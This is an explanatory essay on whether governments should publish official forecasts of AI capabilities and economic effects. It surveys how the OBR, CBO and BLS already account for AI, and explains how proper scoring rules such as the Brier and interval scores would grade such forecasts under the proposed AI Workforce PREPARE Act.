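# Should governments publish official forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects?

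## What official forecasts are and why AI raises the question

An official forecast is a prediction that a public body publishes under its own authority. Governments forecast economic growth, inflation, tax receipts, public borrowing and the weather, and use these forecasts to plan. Some official forecasters have begun to cite AI as a reason why productivity might grow faster or certain occupations might shrink. It is an open question whether governments should go further and publish forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects, mainly because such forecasts are so often wrong.

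A forecast is official because of who stands behind it, not because of how good it is. Banks, universities and think tanks also forecast British growth, and in some years a few of them will come closer than the government's own forecaster. But only one set of forecasts goes into the Budget. Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the UK finance ministry's rulebook for fiscal policy, the government adopts the forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) as the official ones. Ministers may disagree with them but must then explain why to Parliament, which they don't have to do when they ignore a bank's forecast.

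A government can't write a budget without assuming something about growth, because tax receipts and some spending depend on the economy. Income tax receipts depend on how many people work and what they earn, sales tax receipts on what people spend, and benefit payments partly on how many people are out of work. To know whether next year's taxes will cover next year's spending, a minister has to estimate each of these.

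### The bodies that publish them

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is an independent fiscal institution, a public body that forecasts or checks the public finances at arm's length from ministers. At least twice a year, it forecasts the economy and the public finances for the next five years. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives it "complete discretion" over how it does this and requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. Its forecasts determine whether the government is judged to be on course to meet its main fiscal rule, which requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029-30. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that the government will meet the rule with £15 billion to spare.

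In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does comparable work for legislators. Congress created it through a 1974 law, and it gives them an alternative to the figures from the president's budget office. The CBO publishes ten-year budget projections and estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Members of Congress have to work with the projections even if they dislike them, because Congress uses them to determine whether a bill falls under its budget enforcement procedures, according to *CBO Explains How It Develops the Budget Baseline*.

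The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Department of Labor, mostly measures things that have already happened, such as employment. Once a year it also projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. The August 2026 edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects that the US economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. No budget rule depends on that figure. Students, careers counsellors and jobseekers use the projections, as do state agencies, which build local projections from them. Policymakers then use the local projections to decide which training programmes to fund.

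Central banks forecast because interest rates take time to work, and a bank that waits for inflation to arrive will respond too late. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee uses its published inflation projections to make its decisions. At the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), by contrast, each participant in the rate-setting committee submits their own view every quarter of the most likely path for unemployment, inflation and growth, and of the right interest rate. The Fed then publishes the medians and ranges. In June 2026, 18 of the 19 participants submitted projections, according to The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). The exception was the new chair, Kevin Warsh, who told reporters that the exercise was "not helpful in the conduct of policy", according to The National's *Kevin Warsh seeks overhaul of Federal Reserve operations* (2026).

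National weather services, such as Britain's Met Office and the US National Weather Service, issue forecasts every day, often as probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather forecasters learn the outcome within days and can collect thousands of outcomes in a few years, whereas the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has to wait a decade to check each set of projections.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

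Public bodies publish several kinds of statement that readers take for forecasts, but not all of them are. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen. For example, the Office for Budget Responsibility's best estimate is that the British economy will grow by about 1% in 2027, and if growth is 3%, that estimate will have been wrong.

A *projection* describes what would follow from stated assumptions, without a claim that they will hold. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects that the US federal deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. Congress will pass new laws in that time, but the projection does not have to come true to give legislators a fixed baseline for measuring the cost of each new bill.

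The distinction between forecasts and projections is less clear in practice than in the definitions. The OBR must take the government's policies as given and cannot consider alternatives, so its forecasts are also conditional. CBO's deficit projections rest on an economic forecast that CBO does intend as a forecast. The labels are also unreliable, since both the Bank of England and the Fed use "projections" for what they think is most likely to happen. The workable test is whether the publisher vouches for the assumptions as well as the calculations.

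Readers rarely distinguish between a projection and a forecast. In the technical note to its employment projections, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) writes that they are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". The day after the August 2026 release, Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reported that BLS "forecasts job losses" from AI and automation, among them 752,100 office and administrative jobs. A student choosing a course will read the number the same way, and a disclaimer in a technical note probably won't change that.

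A *scenario* is a description of one possible future, usually without a probability. In April 2026, the Bank of England moved from a single forecast to three scenarios because war in the Middle East had made energy prices so hard to predict (Reuters, 2026). In the two milder scenarios in its April *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026), inflation reaches a little over 3½% at the end of the year and then falls back. In the third, energy prices rise sharply and stay high, and inflation peaks at over 6%. Scenarios help people prepare for more than one outcome, but a finance minister who needs a single figure for tax receipts can't use three. Scenarios are also very hard to get wrong, because the publisher doesn't commit to any one of them. By November the Bank was again publishing a central projection, with two scenarios beside it.

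Two more kinds of publication contain no predictions. An AI *exposure measure* rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or has been observed doing. Economists earlier rated occupations similarly by how easily the work could move abroad, and a high rating did not mean that the jobs would move. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) added AI exposure ratings to its projections in 2026, and its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a rating is not a forecast of employment growth or decline. For example, web developers have the highest rating, but BLS projects 7.3% growth for computer and mathematical occupations, the group that includes them.

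A *monitoring report* describes current conditions. On the sixth working day of each month, for example, the Congressional Budget Office publishes total federal spending and revenue for the previous month. A monitoring report on AI measures what AI systems can do now, or how many people and firms use them.

### How a forecast can be wrong

The *error* of a forecast is the gap between what the forecaster expected and what happened. British inflation was 3.5% in September 2026, 0.4 percentage points above the Bank of England's July projection. The Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) attributes the miss mainly to motor fuel prices, which rose when the Bank had expected them to fall.

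An outsider can learn very little from one error of that size. *Bias*, which is error that tends to run in one direction, is more informative. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports that the OBR's forecasts for 2023-24 tended to overestimate growth and underestimate inflation, and underestimated borrowing by a lot. The pandemic and the energy crisis account for some of this, so it doesn't prove that the OBR leans towards optimism. But such patterns are worth looking for, because a reader who knows about a steady bias can correct for it.

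Forecasters can also say in advance how far off they might be. A *prediction interval* is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a central forecast of 3½% for British inflation in 2027. It puts a one-in-five chance on inflation above 4½% and about the same on inflation below 2½%, leaving roughly a 60% chance that it falls in between. The OBR now stresses that a forecast is a spread of possible outcomes and "never just a single path".

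How much trust such a range deserves depends on the forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 60% ranges for many years, about 60% of the outcomes should fall inside them. The forecaster was overconfident if only 30% do, and the ranges were too wide if nearly all do. A single outcome isn't enough to judge calibration, just as one dry day doesn't refute a 70% chance of rain.

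The OBR bases its forecast ranges on its own past errors and assumes that future errors will be similar. That is reasonable for inflation, where its record goes back to 2010. A public body that began forecasting AI next year would have no past errors to use, so its first ranges would be largely guesswork.

### Capabilities and economic effects

An AI forecast can be about capabilities or economic effects. A capability forecast concerns what AI systems will be able to do. It might give a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 some system can reliably complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a month, or reach a given score on an AI benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. An economic forecast concerns what AI will do to output, jobs and tax receipts. A capability forecast can come true even if the economic forecast does not. Firms take time to reorganise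 their work around a new tool, and BLS notes that technology has historically tended to change occupations gradually, even when the technology itself advanced quickly.

It is much harder to forecast the economy without assuming something about AI capabilities. For example, the income tax that customer service staff will pay in 2031 depends on how many of them still have jobs and what they earn. That depends on how many customer queries firms hand over to software, which depends on how many queries the software can resolve, how much it costs and how quickly firms adopt it. A treasury official forecasting this revenue therefore has to assume something about what AI will be able to do in 2031. An official who leaves AI out of the calculation is assuming that it won't matter much by then.

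BLS is unusually open about assuming that technology will advance at its historical pace, and it acknowledges that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress were much faster. It also assumes full employment in the target year, so the number of people available to work determines the number of jobs. If AI made every industry more productive by the same proportion, the projection would show higher output but the same employment. If AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others, the method could shift jobs between them, but BLS has no data for estimating such differences and so doesn't assume any. The projected total can't show mass unemployment caused by AI, however capable AI becomes, because the full-employment assumption rules it out.

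The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimates that productivity growth half a percentage point higher than forecast could cut annual government borrowing by £50 billion, and growth half a point lower could add £40 billion. Either amount is well above the £15 billion margin by which the government meets its main fiscal rule. When the OBR last reviewed its productivity forecast in depth, in 2025, it had to take a view on AI, trade and other influences, and it cut its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Yet neither the OBR nor any of the other bodies described above is responsible for forecasting AI capabilities, even though some of them need an assumption about AI for their own work.

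### The question

Forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects are often wrong. The best argument for governments publishing them anyway is that a government with a five-year budget already assumes some path for AI, and outsiders can check and correct that assumption only if it is published. The best argument against is that people trust an official number more than its accuracy justifies. They choose careers and set budgets by it, and the officials who published it become reluctant to abandon it. Warsh told the Senate in April 2026 that the Fed holds on to its own forecasts for longer than it should, according to ECO's *A nova Fed de Warsh* (2026), a Portuguese news report. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the published interest-rate forecasts are more trouble than they are worth. A pending US bill,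 the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would instead require official forecasts of employment in AI-sensitive occupations and public scores of their accuracy. Those scores could teach people how far to trust the forecasts, or could simply persuade people to ignore them.

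## What governments already publish about AI

Official forecasters in Britain and the United States already account for AI in their forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adds a little to its forecast of US economic growth, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) adds slightly more to its forecast for Britain, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts its projections for some occupations. Other public bodies test AI systems or describe possible futures. Nobody could score most of this material for accuracy, because no outcome would show it to be wrong.

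### AI in the US growth forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger than it would have been without AI. CBO expects the gain to come as more firms adopt generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In a January update, CBO (2026) listed AI among the factors supporting growth as early as 2027 and 2028. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so 0.1 points is presumably a middle estimate.

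If AI added 0.5 points a year to growth instead of 0.1, it would be very hard to tell from the growth figures. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range 34 times as wide as a 0.1-point AI effect. The uncertainty is still large over a longer period. CBO also gives a two-thirds chance that US output, not adjusted for inflation, will grow by between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, which would leave it between about 38% and 82% larger. An AI contribution of 1%, or even 5%, would be hard to detect within that range.

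Economists could try to isolate the AI effect, for example by comparing firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that didn't. But their estimate would depend on what they think would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. CBO's 0.1 points is a forecast that CBO believes, but GDP statistics can't confirm or refute it.

CBO's forecast of total growth is much easier to check. CBO expects growth of 1.8% a year through 2036, whereas the administration expects 3.0%, as AEI notes. Over ten years, the economy would grow by about 20% at CBO's rate and about 34% at the administration's. At least one forecast will be badly wrong, and it should be clear which well before 2036. AI is only part of the disagreement. Lower immigration also holds down CBO's figure, so 3% growth would show that CBO was too pessimistic about the economy, but not necessarily about AI.

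The journalists Lawder and Cowan reported that CBO's small estimate of AI's effect on productivity undercut a central part of the administration's case for lower interest rates, which Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Fed, had also adopted. The argument is usually that AI lets firms produce more without raising prices, so the Fed can cut rates without raising inflation. But CBO lists faster productivity growth, alongside higher federal debt, among the reasons it expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade. That fits standard economics, in which faster growth makes investment more profitable, so firms want to borrow more. People could therefore agree on how much AI would add to productivity and still disagree about whether it would raise or lower interest rates.

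### AI in Britain's budget forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects a larger effect. It explained its reasoning in *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper published alongside its November 2025 Budget forecast. In that forecast, AI's effect grows as firms adopt the technology, until it adds 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth at the end of five years. That is a fifth of the 1.0% productivity growth that the OBR then expected for 2030. It thinks AI will probably raise productivity less over those five years than computers and the internet did before 2008.

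The 0.2 figure is very uncertain. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), its July report on the long-term public finances, repeats the briefing paper's alternatives of less than 0.1 points in one scenario and up to 0.8 in another. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that most of the effect would probably arrive in the second half of the coming decade. If so, the five-year forecast that British budgets depend on ends just before AI begins to have much effect.

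The OBR has described its 0.2-point forecast in two ways, so anyone scoring it would first have to choose between them. In November 2025, it was the effect that AI would reach after five years. In July 2026, the OBR described it as a boost to annual growth "over the next decade", which could mean an average over ten years. On that reading, if AI added nothing for five years and then 0.4 points a year for the next five, the July forecast would be right even though the November one would be wrong.

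In October 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated a 56% chance that the government would meet its main fiscal rule. But its July report gives no probability for the 0.8-point scenario, so a reader can't tell whether the OBR considers it a serious possibility or a remote one. The OBR's optimistic scenario for productivity as a whole, with growth of 1.5% a year, combines a larger boost from AI with a recovery from past economic shocks. If productivity growth does reach 1.5%, nobody will be able to tell from that figure alone how much AI contributed.

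By October 2026 the OBR had almost a year of new evidence, and it left the 0.2 unchanged. It looked for signs of AI in each industry's productivity figures, on the theory that productivity should speed up first in the industries that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 1.3% over the previous three years or so. In professional, scientific and technical services it grew by 3.7% a year, after falling. AI may not explain these gains, because output per worker in hotels and restaurants also went from falling by 3.3% a year to growing by 3.2%, and AI is unlikely to be the reason there. Information and communication had also been growing by 5.6% a year before the pandemic. The OBR drew no firm conclusion, which seems right. In the official survey in September 2026, only 30%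 of British businesses said they used any AI, up from 15% two years earlier.

A more basic problem is that even past productivity growth is also hard to measure. In September 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics changed how it estimates working hours, mainly because it had been undercounting annual leave. On the new figures, British output per hour grew by 1.0% a year between 2010 and 2024, rather than the 0.4% previously estimated. The revision is three times the effect the OBR expects from AI. It also makes some of the OBR's old productivity forecasts look less over-optimistic. Output per worker, which the OBR considers more important for tax receipts, hardly changed.

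### What happens to tax if wages shrink

AI could reduce tax receipts without reducing growth, because the British government taxes wages more heavily than profits. In an example in the OBR's July report, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76, and profits rise by the same amount. The average tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so every pound that moves from wages to profits costs the government 19p. Moving 20% of GDP costs it 3.8% of GDP a year, and total tax falls from about 38% of GDP to under 35%.

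Whether wages shrink at all depends on how firms use AI. In the framework the OBR takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI that replaces workers shifts income towards whoever owns the AI. AI that helps workers raises both wages and profits, so labour's share of income could rise or fall. New jobs that AI creates raise the share if they need a lot of labour. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of around 10% of the British labour force and assist another 30%. Its baseline assumes that these effects roughly cancel out, leaving the shares of wages and profits unchanged. Past data give this assumption some support. Labour's share of British income, including the self-employed and employers' contributions, has stayed at around 55% since the mid-1980s, a period in which both computers and the internet arrived.

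The OBR calls its low-wage scenario highly stylised and places the fall in wages at the upper end of what economists have explored. The scenario also assumes that GDP stays the same as in the baseline, which is hard to believe because AI that halved the share of national income going to wages would presumably raise output too. By simple arithmetic, an economy about 11% larger would bring in as much tax at the scenario's lower overall tax rate as the baseline economy does at its higher one. But the OBR notes that some of the extra profits might end up offshore or in forms that existing taxes don't cover, which would increase the loss of revenue.

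The OBR offers this as a scenario, not a forecast, so no outcome can prove it wrong. A finance minister can use it as a stress test to see roughly how much the tax system depends on people having paid work, which is worth knowing even if the minister thinks the scenario unlikely.

### US employment projections

The BLS projections look much easier for an outsider to check because they include specific figures and dates, such as a loss of 752,100 office and administrative jobs by 2035. But they assume steady technological progress, and BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains when the agency makes exceptions. BLS staff read official data and academic research, interview experts, and choose occupations to study more closely. They then adjust a projection "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change".

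Most of the resulting changes are in computing and mathematics, arts and media, business and office work, and law. In some cases, BLS kept, altered or removed an adjustment from an earlier year rather than making a new one.

The caution is reasonable, since the assumption has generally held up, according to BLS. But convincing evidence about jobs tends to arrive late. If a company released software next month that could do most of a bookkeeper's work, employment data might not show much for a year or two, and until then a cautious forecaster would have little reason to change the figure for 2035. Although BLS can correct its projections every year, a student who chose an accounting course because of the 2026 edition can't reverse that choice so easily.

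If bookkeeping jobs disappear three times as fast as BLS projected, the agency could fairly reply that technology advanced faster than it assumed. An outsider can still compare the projection with the result in 2035, but a large error wouldn't show that BLS had done its calculation badly. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act calls for actual forecasts, so the forecaster would also be responsible for the assumption about technology.

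### How BLS rates exposure to AI

With the August 2026 projections, BLS also published a table that sorts 831 occupations by AI exposure (low, moderate, high or very high). BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the agency based the ratings on a combination of five outside research sources. Three teams (Felten, Raj and Seamans; Eloundou and colleagues; and Eisfeldt and colleagues) rated what AI could do in theory. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Microsoft studied what people actually used their companies' AI systems for.

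| Source | What it measures | Who or what did the rating | Date of the AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether ten uses of AI relate to the abilities a job needs | People in an online survey | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes | Human experts and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same, with separate ratings | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
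| Anthropic | Work tasks for which people and software use Claude | Claude | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Work activities that Copilot assists or performs | Three OpenAI models | Mostly 2024 |

These sources use different scales, so BLS converted every score into a percentile rank. An occupation with a rank of 0.8 scores higher than 80% of the others in the same source. Some sources didn't cover every occupation, so BLS estimated the 211 missing ranks, out of 4,155, from the other sources and from each occupation's broad group.

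BLS then gave each occupation two numbers: the median of its three theoretical ranks and the median of its two ranks for observed use. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 would get 0.8 and 0.6. Finally, BLS used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items together, to sort the occupations into the four categories.

BLS bases its categories on ranks, so they show only how occupations compare with one another. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the table would stay the same. An occupation rated "very high" ranks above most others, but AI may still be unable to do most of the work in it, and a job rated "low" may still be at risk.

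BLS says the categories don't predict employment, wages, productivity or the chance that employers will adopt AI. One reason is that they don't separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. A web developer who can write code twice as fast might put a colleague out of work, or might make websites so cheap that customers order more of them. The sources also treat each job as a set of independent tasks. In practice, if AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, an employer may still need a person for the tenth, and that person could also oversee the other nine.

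According to the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, around half of exposed workers are in roles where AI is more likely to raise their productivity than to take over their tasks. That split comes from the International Monetary Fund, which considered factors such as whether society would accept AI doing the work unsupervised. The UK government adds that more research is needed to find out how far, if at all, exposure ratings predict what happens to jobs.

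The ratings are also old. The three theoretical sources are based on AI no more capable than the systems available in mid-2023, and one of them uses data from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the five sources leave out image and video generation. The data on actual use are newer but may over-represent early adopters. BLS, however, considered agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, when it made its employment projections. A student who looks up an occupation in 2026 therefore sees a projection beside an exposure rating that is based on a quite different idea of what AI can do.

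An economist could check in 2030 whether occupations rated "very high" for exposure had lost more jobs than those rated "low". This would test whether exposure predicts job losses, but it would not test BLS's accuracy.

### Capability reports and scenarios

No government is known to publish dated probabilities for what AI will be able to do. Public bodies publish measurements and scenarios instead.

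The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, produces the most detailed measurements. The first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute measured length by how long a human expert would need. This estimate describes past progress. A reader could extend the trend to forecast that AI would complete tasks eight times as long after two more years, but the institute did not make that forecast.

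Some publications set out scenarios for AI's future, but these cover nearly every possible outcome. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has described four paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, treats a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration as all plausible. The UK Government Office for Science has five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and another in which it falls short of expectations. The White House Council of Economic Advisers compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in a January 2026 report and gathered figures on investment, performance and adoption.

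A ministry can use this to test whether a plan for retraining workers would still make sense if progress stalled or accelerated. But it can't learn how much to spend on each possibility. If acceleration has a 5% chance, a small contingency fund might be enough, while at 50% the ministry should probably redesign its training programmes now. Experts who only call both outcomes plausible haven't given the ministry these odds, so nobody will be able to check their judgment against what happens by 2030.

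The AI Security Institute could also use the data it already has to publish a probability that its doubling trend will continue for another two years, and then report after two years whether it did.

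## How a published forecast is scored

One way to score forecasts is to count how many come true. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published such a count for his experimental tornado forecasts. Twice a day from March to May, he had predicted whether a tornado would occur in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States during the next 8 or 16 hours. By this count, he was right 96.6% of the time.

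Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have done better by predicting "no tornado" every time, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). Those predictions would have been right 98.2% of the time and required no study of the weather.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley predicted no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
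| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Tornadoes are so rare that 2,680 of Finley's 2,708 correct forecasts were that there would be no tornado. Percentage correct counts each of those as much as each of the 28 tornadoes he correctly predicted.

His forecasts were still useful. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, he caught slightly more than half of the tornadoes. When Finley gave a warning, a tornado followed 28% of the time, compared with 0.9% when he didn't. A farmer could use his warnings to decide when to stay near the cellar, but couldn't do that with a constant forecast of no tornado.

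Gilbert proposed ignoring the 2,680 easy forecasts, which leaves 123 occasions on which Finley predicted a tornado or one occurred. He also subtracted the hits expected from luck. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 would have coincided with a tornado, so Gilbert's measure is (28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8), or about 22%. The philosopher Charles Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55%) and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm (3%), which gives 52%. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on both measures. Finley's score is 97%, 52% or 22%, depending on the formula, so readers can't learn much from the score without knowing which formula produced it.

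An agency forecasting AI's effects could get a high percentage in the same way. Every year, it could predict for each of the 831 occupations in the US exposure table that employment would not halve within twelve months. It would probably be right more than 99% of the time, even if it could not spot the occupation that was about to collapse.

### Scoring a probability

Finley had to answer yes or no. When the chance of a tornado was 28%, "no" was more likely to be right, but he still had good reason to warn people. A forecaster who can state a probability doesn't have to choose between yes and no, but probability forecasts need a different kind of score.

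The most common scoring method is the *Brier score*, which dates from 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it stays dry (0.7 squared). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts.

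Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and the score is the unsquared gap, where lower is better. She expects an average score of 0.42 if she says 70% but 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. With squared gaps, she does best by saying 70%, which gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

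This holds for any belief. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when *p* equals *q*.

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for scoring forecasts under which a forecaster expects her best score if she reports what she really believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the honest answer gets the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. Percentage correct is proper but not strictly so, because a forecaster who believes there is a 28% chance of a tornado gets the same credit for "no tornado" as one who believes the chance is 1%, so neither has a reason to report her actual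 probability.

Finley's forecasts show how much this can matter. If his warnings count as 100% and his other forecasts as 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, which is worse than the 0.018 for always forecasting no tornado. If he had said 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.9% instead of "no tornado", he would have scored 0.015, which is better than both. He couldn't have known those exact percentages in advance, so 0.015 somewhat overstates how well he could have done. Still, his forecasts contained information that he couldn't express as yes or no.

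Official scorers don't always choose proper rules. Until the 2018/19 edition of its flu forecasting contest, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a score that also gave credit for probability placed near the outcome. Health officials found this score easier to interpret, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that it was improper, meaning that entrants could expect a better score by reporting something other than their beliefs.

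### Scoring a range

Nobody can forecast employment with a yes or a no, so a forecaster usually gives a range. The *interval score*, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to at least 1968, is a proper scoring rule for ranges. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = (upper end − lower end) + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range.

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the range. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile leaves out 20% at each end, so α is 0.4 and 2 ÷ α is 5. The score is the width of the range plus five times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better.

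The multiplier of five gives forecasters a reason to report the range they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers moving the lower end of her range down by 1,000 jobs. Widening the range adds 1,000 to her score, and lower scores are better. But if the outcome falls below the range, the move also reduces her penalty by 5,000. If she thinks the chance of that is 20%, the expected reduction is 1,000, so she gains nothing by moving the end either way. If she thinks it is 30%, the expected reduction is 1,500, and she should widen the range. Her best choice is therefore to set the lower end where she sees a 20% chance of a lower outcome, and the upper end where she sees a 20% chance of a higher one.

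Counting only how many outcomes fall inside the ranges can make worthless forecasts look well calibrated. A forecaster with 15 occupations could give absurdly wide ranges for nine of them and absurdly narrow ones for the other six. Nine of the 15 outcomes would fall inside, which is the 60% that a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects.

Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation that shows a subtler version of the same problem. They compared three methods of making 95% ranges over 100,000 forecasts, and all three captured about 95% of the outcomes. The method with the narrowest ranges, 3.79 wide on average, got them by shrinking the range when the outcome was hardest to predict. Its interval score was 10.64, where lower is better. The ranges based on the true uncertainty at each moment scored 9.55, even though they were slightly wider, at 4.00 on average.

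A single range also doesn't show how far beyond its ends the outcome could fall. Two forecasters could both put a 20% chance on fewer than 80,000 jobs, even if one has 75,000 in mind and the other 20,000. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the CDC's website during the pandemic, dealt with this by asking each team for a median and 11 ranges, from a 10% range to a 98% range. It then combined the interval scores into a weighted average.

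### What the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (S. 3339) would apply this kind of scoring to official employment forecasts. Its main sponsor is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and its co-sponsors are two Democrats and another Republican. Banks introduced the bill on 3 December 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. The sponsors were still asking colleagues for support on 29 July 2026, at a hearing of a subcommittee that Banks chairs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) lists no amendments. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

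AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's text. Under section 301, the Secretary of Labor would choose at least 15 occupations where a closer look at AI would be especially valuable. The Secretary would consider how much AI might raise or lower demand for each occupation, how many people work in it and whether a detailed forecast is feasible. The Commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), or another forecaster the Secretary picks, would then publish a range for employment in each occupation over the next two, four and eight years. By default, each range would run from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The forecaster would update the ranges every year.

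Each official range would have at least one benchmark forecast beside it, such as a continuation of past trends or the output of a language model. Once the official employment data came out, the Secretary would have 120 days to publish an evaluation. The evaluation would have to use a proper scoring rule, compare the official forecast with the benchmark and report calibration across the whole set of forecasts. A public archive would hold all the forecasts and scores in machine-readable form.

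The government already counts how many people work as bookkeepers, so these forecasts would have an observable outcome, unlike the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of AI's effect on productivity. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Scoring the section 301 forecasts wouldn't require attributing job losses to AI, at least in an ordinary year, because the score would depend only on total employment, whatever theory of AI the forecaster used.

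Section 302 comes closer to forecasts of AI capabilities. It would have the National Science Foundation run a prize competition on short-term questions about AI and jobs. The questions could cover how AI systems perform on benchmarks, how many firms adopt AI and how employment changes in particular occupations. The foundation would score entries at least every six months, using a proper scoring rule, and could also give prizes for well-argued explanations.

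Entrants would make these forecasts, so they would not be official. The government would only ask the questions, keep score and discuss each year whether the results should inform its own forecasts. The foundation would also need to design the prizes carefully, because even with a proper scoring rule, the contest wouldn't encourage honesty if the entrant with the best score took all the money. In a field of 500, an honest forecaster would have little chance of coming first and might do better by gambling on an extreme answer.

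### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation today. The official forecaster thinks AI could reduce that number a lot, and gives a range of 80,000 to 105,000 in four years. The benchmark forecast continues the past trend and gives a range of 95,000 to 110,000. The scores, in thousands of jobs, depend on how many people work in the occupation four years from now.

| Employment after four years | Score of official range (80–105) | Score of trend range (95–110) |
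|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 + 5 × 10 = 75 | 15 + 5 × 25 = 140 |
| 85 | 25 | 15 + 5 × 10 = 65 |
| 100 | 25 | 15 |
| 108 | 25 + 5 × 3 = 40 | 15 |

If employment falls to 70,000, both ranges miss, but the official range misses by less and scores much better. If employment stays at 100,000, both ranges contain the result, and the trend range scores better because it is narrower. The official range scores better only if employment ends up below 93,000.

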